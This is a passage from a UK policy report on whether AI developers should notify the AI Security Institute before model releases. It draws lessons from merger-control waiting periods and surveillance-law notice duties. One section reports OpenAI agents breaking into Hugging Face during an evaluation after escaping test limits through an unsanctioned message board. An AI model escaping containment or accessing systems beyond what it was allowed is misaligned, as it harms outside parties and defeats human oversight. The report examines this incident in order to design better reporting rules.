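AISI gets more time to test if it counts as a trusted partner and the company gives partners the model well before the public. With GPT-5.6, partners had the model 13 days before the public. If AISI had been one of them, with access already arranged and 7 days kept for repairs, it would have had 6 days to test. If a model went directly from American reviewers to the public, AISI would have no time to test it before release.

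Waiting does have one benefit for AISI, because the version it receives is closer to the one the public will use and may already include fixes for problems the Americans found. Six days with that version might be more useful than six days with an early one, but they are not more useful than 23 days. The two governments could avoid most of the loss by testing at the same time.

Telling AISI that a model is coming, without handing it over, may also create a legal difficulty. If the secret framework forbids participants to discuss covered models with foreign governments, a British duty to notify would force them to breach one or the other. A company would presumably put British law ahead of a voluntary undertaking, but it might hesitate if the US government could restrict its exports.

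### What other American rules require before release

Two states have gone further than the federal government in writing duties into law, but neither requires that officials get a fixed period of notice before a launch.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. In that report, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a safety framework.

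"At the same time" means that the state can receive the report on launch day, which is too late for a warning. The law is stricter about what counts as deployment, which includes making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that gives a model to selected customers would therefore normally owe the report before any public launch. This is better than letting the company decide when a model has stopped being experimental.

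SB 53 has one provision that might reveal a model early. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A summary could cover a model months from release, but a model trained and launched between two summaries would not appear in time. The 10²⁶ threshold also probably excludes most of the Claude models of 2026.

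The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing amendments that removed the ban and brought it close to California's SB 53. The Act requires a similar report before or at deployment, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

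A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer to a standstill. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would forbid a company to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the company took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and supplied the information the department asked for. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no notice period before launch.

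| Rule | Duty before release | Minimum notice | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | None; developers may give access for up to 30 days before partner release | None | In effect; framework unpublished as of 13 October |
| SB 53, California | Publish a transparency report before or at deployment | None | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Publish a similar report before or at deployment | None | Signed; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
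| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Take part in federal testing before deployment | None fixed | Bill; not passed |

Two newer federal bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, respond to the events of the summer, but neither has become law. The Center for American Progress calls them early attempts to deal with some of the problems it sees in how the government handles frontier models.

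Congress could also weaken the state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended legislation to set a single national standard for AI governance, according to Ropes & Gray. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be introduced again.

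## How merger law combines notice with a ban on completing

For half a century, companies making a large enough acquisition have had to notify a public authority and wait to complete the deal (take ownership) until the authority has had time to check whether it would harm competition. Neither the EU AI Act nor any American law in force makes a developer give notice of a model and then wait before releasing it.

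The United States adopted its rule because officials were learning of mergers too late. Before 1976, companies often completed doubtful mergers before anyone in government had examined them, according to the *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which share the work of merger review. Even when the government later proved that a merger was illegal, judges were often unwilling to undo it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) notes that supporters of advance notice compared undoing a merger to "trying to unscramble an omelet". An open-weight release is even harder to undo, because a court can order a merged company to sell a business but cannot recall every downloaded copy of a model.

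### Thirty days in the United States

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 applies to deals above a certain value. That value was $133.9 million in July 2026, according to Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR* (2026). For some deals, the size of the companies also matters. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies have to report 15 to 20% of American deals.

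Under the Act, as published on GovInfo, the waiting period starts when both agencies have received completed notices from the buyer and the seller. It lasts 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is offering shareholders cash for their shares. During that time the agencies can end the period early, let it run out, or demand more documents and data, which lawyers call a second request.

A second request extends the ban until the companies have answered it and for up to 30 days afterwards. If the agency sends the request on the last day of the first period, the arithmetic is:

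total wait = 30 days + time taken to answer + 30 days

A company that takes 100 days to answer waits 160 days in all, and one that answers in 40 days waits 100. The company's own delay therefore lengthens its wait, as in the earlier example of a stopped clock. The agency can extend the wait further only with the company's agreement or an order from a federal court.

To stop a merger, either agency has to persuade a judge before the waiting period ends. It cannot block the deal just by refusing to clear it. If it does nothing, the companies may complete the deal. Although it rarely does so, the government can still challenge the merger years later.

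Most reviews end within the first 30 days. In the year to September 2025 the agencies received notice of 2,006 deals. They could legally have sent a second request in 1,944 of these and did so in 41, or 2.1%. They took action against 18 mergers that year, including two that the companies did not have to report. The largest deals got the most attention, with second requests in four of the 19 worth over $10 billion and in none of the 195 worth between $200 million and $300 million.

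The number of notices has since risen. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) adds up the FTC's monthly figures to 2,555 for the year to September 2026. That total is preliminary, and the previous year's final count was about 4.5% lower than its preliminary count.

A fixed deadline does not give the authority more staff when the number of notices rises. Reported deals more than doubled between the 2020 and 2021 fiscal years, from 1,637 to 3,520, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66, and their share fell from 3.0% to 1.9%. The extra deals may have been less harmful, or the authority may have been short of staff and let more cases through.

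### Why the hard cases take most of a year

The two statutory periods add up to 60 days, but hard cases take far longer. *Transparency In Merger Enforcement*, by the law firm Akin, reports that second-request investigations with a published outcome lasted just under ten months on average in the first half of 2026, down from over 12 months a year earlier. Those that ended without any statement from the agency took about eight months. The figures are Akin's own, but they include cases that the agencies do not publish.

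Much of the difference presumably comes from the time companies need to collect documents, and from their agreements not to close as soon as the law allows. The FTC and several states sued on 2 December 2026 to block Cintas's $5.5 billion purchase of UniFirst, two months after both companies certified that they had answered their second requests. The statutory 30 days would have run out a month before the suit. Companies agree to wait because officials who had not finished reading the documents by day 30 would probably sue.

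In July 2026 the Justice Department announced a return to more targeted second requests. The companies first hand over the material most likely to settle the case, and if it satisfies the department, they need not produce the rest. In return, they promise to wait longer before closing if the department carries out a full investigation, as Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* explains. AISI could similarly ask first for the developer's own results on the most worrying ability, because these may settle whether a model needs weeks of outside testing.

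### What makes a notice complete

The American agencies can "bounce" an incomplete notice, and the law firm Bona Law notes that the 30-day wait then doesn't begin until the company has fixed it. If an incomplete notice could start the wait, officials would spend much of it asking for the missing information.

A strict rule could leave a company stuck if it cannot produce some of the required information, so the Act lets it file what it has with a statement of reasons for the gaps. Within each agency, a senior official who is not responsible for the case also hears complaints that a second request is unduly burdensome or that the company has already answered it.

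How much the form can ask for is disputed in court. The FTC estimated that the old form took an average of 37 hours to prepare. In 2023 it proposed one that would have taken 144 hours, then adopted a 68-hour version, which took effect in February 2025. A federal court in Texas struck that version down a year later. The judge pointed out that 92% of reported deals lead to no investigation, so nearly all the extra work fell on companies whose deals nobody questioned. The judge also said the FTC had not named one illegal merger in 46 years that the longer form would have caught. The FTC has appealed.

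That ruling was based on American law, but its reasoning also applies to AI notices. An authority that requires a safety file with every notice will mostly collect files on models it never tests. It can get nearly the same protection from a short form and a right to ask for more information.

To be complete, a filing must also be honest. In August 2026 the private equity firm KKR agreed to pay $250 million, over 20 times the previous record under the HSR Act, to settle allegations about at least 16 deals. The government had accused it of altering documents in eight filings, leaving out required documents in ten and not filing at all for two deals, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). KKR admitted no wrongdoing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Record DOJ Penalty for Alleged “Systemic” HSR Violation* notes that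 neither agency claimed that any of the deals had harmed competition. The European Commission also says KKR may have supplied incorrect or misleading information about a $23.7 billion purchase, according to Law360's *EU Says PE Firm KKR May Have Misled Merger Review*.

Developers have the same temptation as merging companies to leave out awkward internal documents, and AISI would be even less likely to notice the omission. A penalty that applies only when a model turns out to be dangerous would not solve this problem.

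### Early clearance

A company can ask the American agencies to end the wait early, and for years they usually agreed. In the 2016 fiscal year they granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests, or 80%. In February 2021 they suspended the practice. They granted five requests in the 2022 fiscal year, none in 2023 and three in 2024, although companies still made hundreds a year.

The agencies resumed early clearance when the longer form came into use, and granted 265 of 911 requests (29%) in the 2025 fiscal year. This rate understates the recovery because the suspension was still in force for the first four months of that year.

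The agencies could stop ending the wait early without any change to the Act, because it provides only that they "may" do so. For about four years, nearly every harmless deal had to wait the full 30 days. Developers would have reason to distrust a British law that offered early clearance with the same discretion.

### What happens to companies that go ahead early

A company that breaks the American rules can be fined up to $53,088 a day, a rate that the law firm Akerman still gave as current after the KKR settlement. In a recent example of a broken standstill, two sister companies, XCL and Verdun, had agreed to buy the oil company EP Energy through Verdun for $1.4 billion. According to the FTC, EP let them take over significant parts of its daily business before the waiting period ended. The alleged breach lasted 94 days (Demetriou, *FTC secures record USD5.68 million gun-jumping penalty*).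 The companies agreed to pay a total of about $5.7 million, or 0.4% of the deal price.

The case also shows that companies can carry out part of a merger before it is approved. Nobody had signed over the shares, but the buyers were already running parts of the business. An AI developer waiting for permission to release a model could similarly give it to selected customers or use it throughout its own operations.

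A daily fine at the American rate would hardly deter a frontier developer. The company in the earlier example, which released its model on day 12 of a 30-day period, would owe at most 18 × $53,088, or about $956,000, and might well earn that back on the first morning of sales.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to split a deal so that each part falls below it. In July 2026 the FTC announced a $12 million settlement with two medical companies, Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech. Edwards had bought a Genesis subsidiary in 2024 for $115 million plus possible later payments, when the threshold was $119.5 million. It had also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis, and the FTC alleged that the companies had split one deal in two to avoid review. The companies deny wrongdoing. One day after buying the subsidiary, Edwards tried to buy the subsidiary's only competitor. Developers could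 split a training run or a release in much the same way, so a law with a threshold needs a rule for adding the parts together.

### The EU's 25 working days

The EU Merger Regulation of 2004 covers the largest deals, measured mainly by the companies' turnover, and is stricter than the American Act on several points. The companies may not complete a deal until the European Commission has approved it. The first phase lasts 25 working days, starting on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notice. This rises to 35 working days if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case. If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days, which can be extended to 125.

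The Commission can suspend its review deadline when a company fails to supply information and the Commission has to require it by formal decision. If the Commission misses the deadline, the law treats the deal as approved. This is more generous to companies than the American rule, under which the government may still sue.

The Commission clears more than nine in ten notified mergers in the first phase, which lasts 25 working days. But much of the work happens earlier, because companies normally show officials a draft and exchange questions with them for weeks or months before they file. Without that stage, the Commission could hardly decide a complicated case in 25 working days.

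Fines for completing early can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company, completed its purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail in August 2021, while the European Commission was still examining the deal, and in 2023 the Commission fined it €432 million. The following year the EU's highest court held that the Commission had never had the power to review the deal, so the fine no longer applied. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal did not meet the ordinary turnover thresholds, and the Commission had relied on a new reading of another rule. A British standstill for AI would mostly bind American companies with expensive lawyers, who could get fines overturned in the same way if the law were vague about which models it covers.

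### Britain's voluntary system

Britain has no general duty to report a merger and no general ban on completing one before the regulator clears it. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, companies can choose whether to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA monitors the news for deals it may want to investigate, and can normally open a full inquiry up to four months after a merger has been completed and made public. It can order the companies to keep their businesses separate in the meantime.

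If companies do notify, the CMA has 40 working days for its first phase, starting when it confirms that the notice is complete. It can extend that period if a company fails to answer a formal demand for information. Before the clock starts, the companies submit drafts and the CMA asks questions. This informal stage has no statutory limit and used to take longer than the review itself, so in 2025 the CMA set a target of 40 working days for it. The CMA also set a target of 25 working days for clearing simple cases in the first phase.

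Companies can choose whether to notify the CMA of a merger, as AI developers now choose whether to come to AISI, but the resemblance is fairly superficial. A company that does not notify the CMA risks being ordered to sell what it has just bought, so companies with doubtful deals tend to come forward. AISI has no comparable power over developers.

### Five working days for the largest digital companies

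Parliament decided that the voluntary system was not enough for the largest digital companies. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate companies with strong and lasting market power in a digital activity. The CMA designated Google and Apple in October 2025. A designated company must report a purchase before completing it if the purchase is worth at least £25 million and takes the company's stake in a business with a UK connection past 15%, 25% or 50%.

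The report only has to contain enough information for the CMA to decide whether to investigate or to order the companies to stay separate. The CMA has five working days to say whether the report is sufficient. Once it accepts the report, the company must wait five more working days before completing the deal. If the CMA does nothing in that time, the company may go ahead, though the CMA can still investigate under its ordinary powers. The penalty for failing to report can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

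Of these systems, this one probably comes closest to what a notification duty for AI would need. It applies to a few named companies that do deals often, and it doesn't require the authority to finish its assessment during the wait. Five working days would be too short even for the quick check described earlier, but it is long enough for officials to read a short report, ring the company and decide whether they want to know more. The scheme works because the CMA already has powers it can use when the wait ends. An AI version that gave AISI only the report would leave it better informed but with no new powers.

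### National security deals

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is much harsher. Buyers must notify the government before their stake in a company working in certain sensitive fields, including some kinds of AI, passes 25%, and again before it passes 50% or 75%. Officials must decide whether to accept the notice as soon as reasonably practicable. Once they accept it, ministers have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment.

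A full assessment takes up to another 30 working days, which ministers can extend by 45, and by longer if the buyer agrees. During this assessment, the clock stops while the government waits for information it has formally demanded. It keeps running during the first six weeks, so officials who still lack an answer near the end of that period have a reason to call the deal in.

The Act requires ministers to decide in time, but if they failed to, the buyer would still have no clearance and would probably have to go to court to get a decision. A deal completed without approval is void, so in law the buyer has acquired nothing, although ministers can validate the deal later. The buyer may also be fined up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the people responsible can be imprisoned for up to five years.

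In the year to March 2025, the government received more than a thousand notices and called in roughly one deal in twenty. So even under such a severe law, most buyers had an answer within the first six weeks.

| System | What starts the clock | First wait | What stops or extends it | If the authority does nothing | If the company goes ahead early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US HSR Act | Both agencies have complete notices | 30 days | Second request, until answered plus up to 30 days | Deal may close; later challenge possible | Up to $53,088 a day |
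| EU Merger Regulation | Complete notice | 25 working days | Failure to supply information; concessions; second phase | Deal counts as approved | Fine of up to 10% of turnover |
| UK voluntary system | CMA confirms notice is complete | No general ban; review takes up to 40 working days | Failure to answer a formal demand | CMA normally loses its power four months after a public completion | Lawful unless the CMA has ordered a halt |
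| UK designated digital companies | CMA accepts the report | 5 working days | Nothing, once it has started | Deal may close; later inquiry possible | Fine of up to 10% of turnover |
| UK national security | Government accepts the notice | 30 working days | Call-in; unanswered demands during the full assessment | No approval | Deal void; fines and prison |

### Where AI models differ from mergers

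A merger happens once, on a date that the companies plan around, and their contract usually says how long they will wait for the authorities before either side can withdraw. If the buyer means to keep the business for ten years, a 30-day delay is 0.8% of that time. A frontier model has a much shorter life. If a developer expects its new model to lead the market for four months, which is only an assumption, a 30-day wait takes up a quarter of the period in which the model is worth most.

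A long second phase would be worse. OpenAI publicly launched GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra only 56 days apart. If a review took ten months, as hard American merger cases do, several newer models could come out before it ended. The developer would probably abandon the model long before then, so stopping the clock with no time limit would in practice ban its release.

Models also keep changing while officials examine them. Merger law offers no good solution to this, because the terms of a merger are mostly settled by the time the companies file. METR was a week into its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it learned which version was final. If a 30-day clock had started with the first version, METR would have spent the first week testing a version that was never released. If each new version had restarted the clock, OpenAI would have had a reason not to change the model, even to fix a simple fault that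 testers had found.

Geography matters even more for a British law. A company can rarely buy the American half of a business before the British half, so it usually holds up the whole deal until every authority with a standstill has finished. A fairly small country can therefore delay a worldwide merger. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can launch it everywhere else and switch it off for British users. Open-weight releases are more like mergers, because a company can't publish a file for the whole world except Britain.

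The argument for banning completion, that merged companies are hard to split up, is weaker for a model that the developer hosts, because the developer can withdraw the model in an afternoon. But withdrawing it can't undo an attack that somebody carried out with it in the first week.

Merger authorities can also rely on contracts, sales figures and internal emails that exist on the day of filing, but much of what AISI wants to know about a model can only be learned by testing it. Sorting the cases would still save AISI work, but much less than it saves the American agencies, which closely examine about 2% of deals. In the earlier example, AISI gave a full assessment to 8 of 40 releases, or 20%.

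### What a law on models could borrow

The completeness rule is the part of merger law that carries over best to AI models. A law could treat a notice about a model as complete only once AISI's testers can use the model. The ten-day wait for access in the earlier examples would then come before the 30 days instead of during them. After setting aside a week for repairs, AISI would have 23 days of useful testing time instead of 13. The developer would wait 40 days from sending the notice if it took the full ten to provide access, but it could shorten that by having the connection ready. As in merger law, the developer would need somebody senior to complain to if AISI kept finding fault with an adequate notice.

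Pausing the waiting period works for models too, as long as only the developer's own delays pause it. If AISI has too many models to test in the same month, the wait should still end on schedule, because AISI's capacity is the government's responsibility. Under a rule like the one for national security deals, where a buyer who hears nothing has no approval, companies would have to wait whenever AISI was short of staff, and AISI would gain a veto that Parliament might not have intended. The American combination seems better suited because the wait ends automatically and the authority can still use whatever powers it has afterwards.

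Early clearance matters more for models than for mergers, because each day of waiting costs the developer more. A quick check that finds nothing to fix takes about 11 days, so a 30-day wait could end 19 days early for a developer that had already provided access. The American suspension of early clearance is a reason for the law to require that the wait end when AISI's planned tests are finished, rather than leave early clearance as a discretionary practice that a new director can withdraw.

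Penalties would have to scale with turnover, as they do in the EU and under the UK's digital markets law, because a daily fine in the tens of thousands means little to companies of this size. Merger law's confidentiality rules would need little change. The HSR Act exempts filings from freedom-of-information requests and generally forbids officials to publish them, and a developer will want at least that much protection before telling a government its launch date.

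Voiding the transaction, as merger law allows, would not work for a model release. When a court declares that a buyer never acquired any shares, the register of shareholders can eventually be corrected to match. If a court declared a model release void on the same grounds, everyone who had downloaded the model would still have it.

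## Which releases and updates must be notified

Merger law can tie its waiting period to one event, the completion of the deal, but a frontier model comes into use in stages. A UK law therefore has to specify which stage triggers the duty to notify. If that stage is too late, a company could do a lot with a model before AISI hears about it.

Vague wording could have the same effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a proposed American framework, cites the example of a US law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, there is still no settled definition of a "critical" incident that a company must report.

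### Six possible triggers

A law can require notice within a set time after an event, as the EU does with its compute threshold, or a set time before it. Notice afterwards is good enough for the start of training, because no one can use the model yet, but notice of a release has to come before the release.

| Event | What AISI learns | What it misses | How a developer could avoid or delay notice |
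|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts | A large model is coming, and roughly how much compute it will take | Its abilities, its safeguards and whether it will ever go on sale | Train an older model further and call the result an update |
| Training ends | Total compute and the first test results | Finished safeguards and release plans | Keep training until the launch |
| Staff first use the model | The company has a working model, and what it does with it | The release date and the final safeguards | Call the use testing or research |
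| First outside user | Who will get the model, and when | Everything that happened inside the company | Describe early customers as testers |
| Public launch | The final version and its safeguards | All earlier use, inside and outside | Run a long preview |
| Publication of weights | Nobody will be able to withdraw the model | Any harm the hosted version has already done | Let another organisation publish them |

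The start of training is fairly easy to date, because thousands of chips begin work at once. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that California's SB 53 already covers a developer once it has begun training a model above the threshold. If the start of training also triggered notices, many would concern models that are never released, since companies abandon some runs and use others only for research. The law would also have to count the original and any later training compute together, or a developer could pass off months of further training as an update.

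The end of training is much harder to date. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, so a company that wanted to delay its notice could truthfully say it had not finished.

### Internal use and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation. According to Onwurah's House of Commons letter, they escaped the limits of the test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. She asked the minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate.

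A duty tied to public launch would not have covered this event, whether the model was still unreleased or already on sale. A duty that began with internal use might have covered it, but only if "use" were carefully defined, because OpenAI could reasonably have argued that its staff were testing the model, not using it. A definition based on internet access would also have failed, because the agents had to break out of their test environment to reach the internet. It would be safer to require notice when a developer first runs a large model as an agent for any purpose, including testing. One notice per model should be enough at this stage, since a company may try dozens of versions in a month.

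This notice would not have prevented the break-in. AISI would have known that the model existed and could have asked how the company contained its agents, which would have been useful but would not have guaranteed a good answer. The notice also would not have replaced an incident report. According to Kodama and Chen, California requires these reports within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU code requires them within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. California's rules also cover a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls, but exclude behaviour in evaluations designed to bring out deception. That exclusion makes sense for a staged exercise, but a British version should not extend it to harm outside the test, such as this break-in at a real company.

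Some models may never leave the company. Byrne told the Prime Minister on 30 November that the urgent debate was about companies beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". A developer could do that for a year with a model it never meant to sell. Of the post-training events in the table, only internal use would bring that model to AISI's attention.

### Previews for selected customers

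In the earlier EU example, the company finished its main training run on day 23 and launched the model on day 83. Suppose a British law required notice 30 days before public launch, on day 53, and the company gave the model to selected customers on day 38. Those customers would have been using it for 15 days when AISI first heard of it. A longer preview would widen the gap, and a preview with no public launch date would never require a notice. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations in much this way.

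Counting the notice period back from the day the first outside user gets access would close the gap, but in the example, notice would then be due on day 8, in the middle of training. The company would have to either commit to a preview date before it knew how good the model was or start the preview later.

Parliament has good reason to avoid making previews too hard. Burnham told MPs that developers should aim to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", and a preview for people who defend computer networks does that. Parliament could require notice before a preview but apply any standstill only to wider release. The American order, by contrast, ends the government's early access when partners get the model.

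Giving a model to AISI, METR or a hired testing company should not count as a release. Otherwise the developer would have to give notice, and perhaps wait, before anyone could start the tests that the notice is meant to allow. The exception needs to be narrow, because a company can call any early customer a tester. A workable dividing line is whether the outsiders use the model for their own purposes. A bank that tries the model on its own software is a customer, even if it reports faults to the developer.

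The first outside user should also count, whatever country they are in. If only British users counted, a developer could sell a model in America for months without telling AISI. In practice, the duty would still reach only developers that do business in Britain.

### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights needs a separate notice, even if the company has been selling the same model for a year. When a company hosts a model, it can filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts and ban users. These protections don't apply to downloaded copies, and people who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. AISI's earlier tests of the hosted version would therefore be a poor guide to the released model's safeguards, though still a fair guide to its abilities.

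The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects the low cost of open-weight models to speed up their adoption worldwide, so systems developed abroad could become widely embedded in the British economy. Many of their developers are Chinese, and some may have no British office or customers, so the duty would work best on companies that publish some models and sell others. These companies could try to avoid the duty by passing a model's parameters to a university or partner to publish. To prevent this, the law could place the duty on whoever controls the parameters and permits their release.

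Theft is different, because the developer has no plan to notify. The EU code deals with it under incident reporting.

### What phone and internet companies must already tell the government

UK law already requires some companies to warn the government before they change a product. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs how police and intelligence agencies obtain people's communications. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added section 258A to it, in force since 20 June 2025, which lets the Secretary of State give a company a "notification notice" requiring it to report certain planned changes to the government.

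The idea is about a decade old. Fortune (2016) reported that a draft code attached to the original bill would require major communications companies to tell the government about new products in advance. Companies under some other kinds of notice already had to do so. Section 258A extends the duty to companies that help the authorities without such a notice.

A notification notice can be given only to a postal or telecommunications operator, or a company planning to become one, that has helped with a warrant, authorisation or other notice under the Act. The government's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) counts messaging apps, webmail and cloud services as telecommunications, including foreign ones with users in Britain. The minister must first consult the company, weigh the costs and benefits, and judge the notice necessary and proportionate. A confidential annex lists the services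 the notice covers. The government's *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* expected only a small number of companies to receive a notice, and said that requiring every operator to report every change would be unmanageable.

Under the *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025*, a change must be notified if it would have a "material effect" on an operator's ability to help with warrants and similar demands. Examples include closing a service or keeping customers' data for less time. The regulations exempt operators that serve no more than 10,000 people, and software repairs that do not alter what the software is meant to do.

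The company must give notice "a reasonable time" before the change, but the Act doesn't set a number of days. The code's examples show that the time depends on the size of the change. A company that cuts its data retention from six months to five must give notice, but one that cuts it from six months to seven days should give notice earlier. If officials need more information, they will contact the company within 10 working days.

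Section 258A does not let ministers block the change, and the company does not need their consent. But ministers can use a separate power to give the company a technical capability notice, which requires it to build or keep a means of access to data. They must first hold a new consultation and get a Judicial Commissioner's approval. If the company asks for a review of the notice, it must leave any existing access in place during the review for up to 180 days, or longer if the company, the minister and the commissioner all agree.

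Most of the objections concerned this combination of powers. The Record reported Apple's complaint that a company would have to report a security update, then obey an order to hold it back even while appealing. Apple later called the plans "an unprecedented overreach" in a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Warns Proposed UK Law Could 'Secretly Veto' Global User Protections* (2024). In its *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing*, techUK feared that officials would use a company's warning to start another process, which would amount to a power to block the change. CCIA, an international trade association for technology companies, told Parliament that the bill would create "a de facto veto on product development".

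In *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024: Response to consultation* (2025), the Home Office replied to such concerns by repeating that a notification notice carries no veto. It also said that the notice would neither speed up a technical capability notice nor automatically lead to one. This describes section 258A correctly but does not fully answer the critics, because without the early warning ministers might learn of a change too late to start the process that can delay it.

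Companies also wanted clearer terms. ITIF (2025), an American think tank, proposed covering only changes that "demonstrably and significantly" affect lawful access. CCIA (2025) wanted a clear timeline for the Home Office's review of changes. The Home Office answered that it had deliberately kept "relevant change" and "reasonable time" broad because companies vary so much, and that each company could settle the details during consultation. Some respondents worried about having no grace period. The Home Office replied that a notice can specify when it takes effect.

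The Home Office answered the objection that notices would hold back innovation by saying that the wider system had operated for decades without a demonstrable effect. This is weak evidence, because a company under a notification notice is not allowed to reveal that the notice exists, so the public would probably never know if it had dropped a product because of one.

Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, defended the regulations in a Commons committee on 3 June 2025, arguing that private companies should not be able to remove investigators' powers unilaterally by changing their technology (Hansard, *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)*, 2025). A minister responsible for AI could similarly argue that a company should not be able to start selling a powerful hacking tool before the people who defend British networks know it is coming.

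Ministers could not use section 258A for that purpose, because it covers only changes that affect help with warrants. Its method of choosing companies would also need adapting, because a minister can consult a phone company that has answered warrants for years but may not have heard of a new AI developer. An AI duty should therefore apply automatically to any developer above a threshold, with a power to add others by name. "A reasonable time" is also a poor standard for companies competing to launch first, since each would have reason to think a short time reasonable.

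### When an update needs a notice

Developers update their models constantly, and most updates are of no interest to AISI. If the law required notice of every change, officials would have to pick out the important ones from hundreds of reports on tone and response speed. But a law that covered only new models would let a company avoid giving notice by releasing a much stronger model in stages under the old name.

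The "material effect" test in the 2025 regulations is a good starting point. For AI, a developer would have to give notice if it had reason to expect an update to increase dangerous abilities materially, weaken safeguards or open the model to a new class of users. "Reason to expect" is better than ITIF's "demonstrably", because nobody can demonstrate an update's effects before testing it.

Each update must be compared with the last version notified to AISI, not with the previous month's version. Suppose the law presumes that a rise of 10 percentage points on a hacking test is material. A model that scored 40% in its notice then gets four monthly updates, each adding 3 points. No single update comes near the threshold, but the fourth brings the score to 52%, which is 12 points above the notified version, so a new notice is due. The threshold can only supplement the general test, because a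 model that already scores 93% cannot rise by 10 points.

The notification test must also cover changes to the product around the model. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token allowance let the same model complete much longer tasks. A developer that gave customers a similar increase, or connected the model to new tools, could make it far more dangerous without further training.

Urgent repairs need an exemption like the one for software defects. If someone finds a way round a model's safeguards, the company should close the gap the same day and tell AISI afterwards. The Internet Society's *Home Office IPA Response* (2025) shows where such an exemption can fall short, objecting that a company must still report adding encryption to a service, although most users would call it an improvement. The code confirms that this change may have to be reported. An AI company might likewise retrain a model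 to refuse more requests and find that it had also become better at writing malicious code. The exemption should therefore apply only if the repair leaves the model's dangerous abilities roughly unchanged.

The 10,000-user exemption would not suit AI. A preview for 50 organisations may involve the most capable model a company has ever built.

Kodama and Chen note that under the EU code, a company need not bring in outside evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". Britain could use this comparison to decide how much testing to do, while still requiring the notice. The developer would briefly explain why it thought the new version was no more dangerous, and AISI could accept that explanation or ask for access.

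### What a notice should contain

In most cases, a company would need to send only two short notices, one when its staff first run the model as an agent and one before any outside release. It would send another if it later published the weights.

| Information | First notice | Release notice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Working name, and any earlier model it builds on | The version the company intends to release |
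| Compute | Estimated total | Latest total |
| Abilities | Forecast and any early results | Results of the company's own tests for dangerous abilities |
| Safeguards | How the company contains and monitors the model | Which safeguards are ready and which are unfinished |
| Plans | Expected uses inside the company | Dates for any preview, public launch and publication of weights |
| Access | Somebody who can answer questions | When AISI can start testing, on which version, and whether another government has asked the company to wait |

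A developer should already have nearly all of this information, so the notice could be a few pages with existing test reports attached. The last entry would have helped AISI in September 2026, when it needed to know whether the company or the White House was the obstacle.

The release notice needs firm dates, or at least a narrow range. Otherwise a company could give notice in January that it would launch "in the first half of the year", wait out a 30-day notice period, and then release the model on any day until the end of June.

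### When plans change

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If the law had required 30 days' notice, AISI would have heard of the model between 1 September and 1 October, depending on the launch date, and might well have begun testing a model that was never released.

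Some of that work would have been wasted, but AISI would have been able to study a model that OpenAI itself considered unfit for release and compare its results with OpenAI's. A developer should be able to withdraw a notice without penalty, since it might otherwise launch a model it had doubts about to avoid a fine. When it withdraws a notice, it should give the reason and state whether staff still use the model, because a model too unreliable for customers may still be writing code inside the company. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A successor like that should have its own notice, though the notice could refer to the earlier one and AISI could reuse its tests.

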